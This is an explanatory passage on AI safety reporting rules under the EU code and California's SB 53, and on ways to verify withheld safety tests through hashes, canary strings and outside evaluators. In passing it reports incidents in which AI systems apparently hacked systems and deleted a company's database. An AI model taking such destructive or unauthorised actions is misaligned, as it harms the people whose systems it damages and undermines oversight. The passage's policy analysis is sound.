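The AI Office normally receives the model report without redactions. The company has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken its safeguards. An outsider may therefore learn less from the summary than from a good system card, and has to rely on the AI Office to check the rest. The code also doesn't require companies to report how often a safeguard refuses legitimate requests, even though such refusals are one of the main drawbacks of a fix.

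### What California requires

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could meet the last requirement with one sentence, and the law doesn't require figures from before and after a safeguard is added.

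Its most useful provision against safetywashing bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that invented a test result could face a civil penalty, but one that accurately reported a weak test probably would not, unless it presented the result misleadingly.

The law also lets companies redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

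"Catastrophic" means a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Grok's images of real people and the deletion of PocketOS's database would fall outside this definition. A hack by OpenAI's AI was more alarming, but the law did not cover it either, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Pho also reports that Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

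In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law's approach as trusting companies to choose their safety practices while giving the government power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report concludes that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September 2026. The governor's office calls them the first American standards for outside audits of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Auditors could check what outsiders cannot check from a published summary, if they can see the tests and the model.

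### Secrecy and verification

Companies have good reasons not to publish every test. Attackers could use a collection of working jailbreaks, and a detailed question about a virus could teach readers something dangerous. Developers can also train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes its later scores on those questions unreliable.

Companies sometimes leave out much more than these reasons justify. They can publish the number of attempts, the testers' experience and the refusal rate for chemists without helping anyone build a weapon. They can also publish an example from a sensitive test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) recommends publishing one question from each set, with dangerous details such as the name of a virus removed.

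Delayed release works well for ordinary software flaws. A vendor can withhold the proof of concept until users have had time to install the patch, then publish it so that anyone can check the fix. Similarly, under the EU code, a company generally can't delay publication of independent researchers' findings about its models for more than 30 business days after learning of them, unless publication would seriously increase the risk. Developers can also publish a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the test file, on the day of the test, so that readers can confirm the file is unchanged when it is released later. Delay helps little with instructions for a weapon, which may be as dangerous in five years as they are now.

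If a test must stay private, an outside organization can hold it and run it. SecureBio, for example, withholds the answers to its private tests and gives AI companies only overall scores, so the companies can't tune a model to particular questions. Its contracts forbid training on the tests, and it adds canary strings, unique pieces of text that make leaked questions easier to find in training data.

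Private testing is limited by the access testers get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outside evaluators often have limited model access, information and time. They point out that the EU code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code also lets companies go without outside evaluators in two cases: when a model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or when a company has made reasonable efforts and found no evaluator.

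McCaslin and colleagues suggest a way to give the public some benefit from private checks. The developer sends the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's signed statement in its report. Readers then have to trust the institute instead of the company, which is an improvement if the institute is free to disagree in public. A vague statement such as "We reviewed the developer's safety tests" could mean that the evaluators only read slides for a few hours. A useful statement would specify the model version, whether the evaluators tested it with and without safeguards, how many hours they spent, and which of the company's conclusions they could not confirm.
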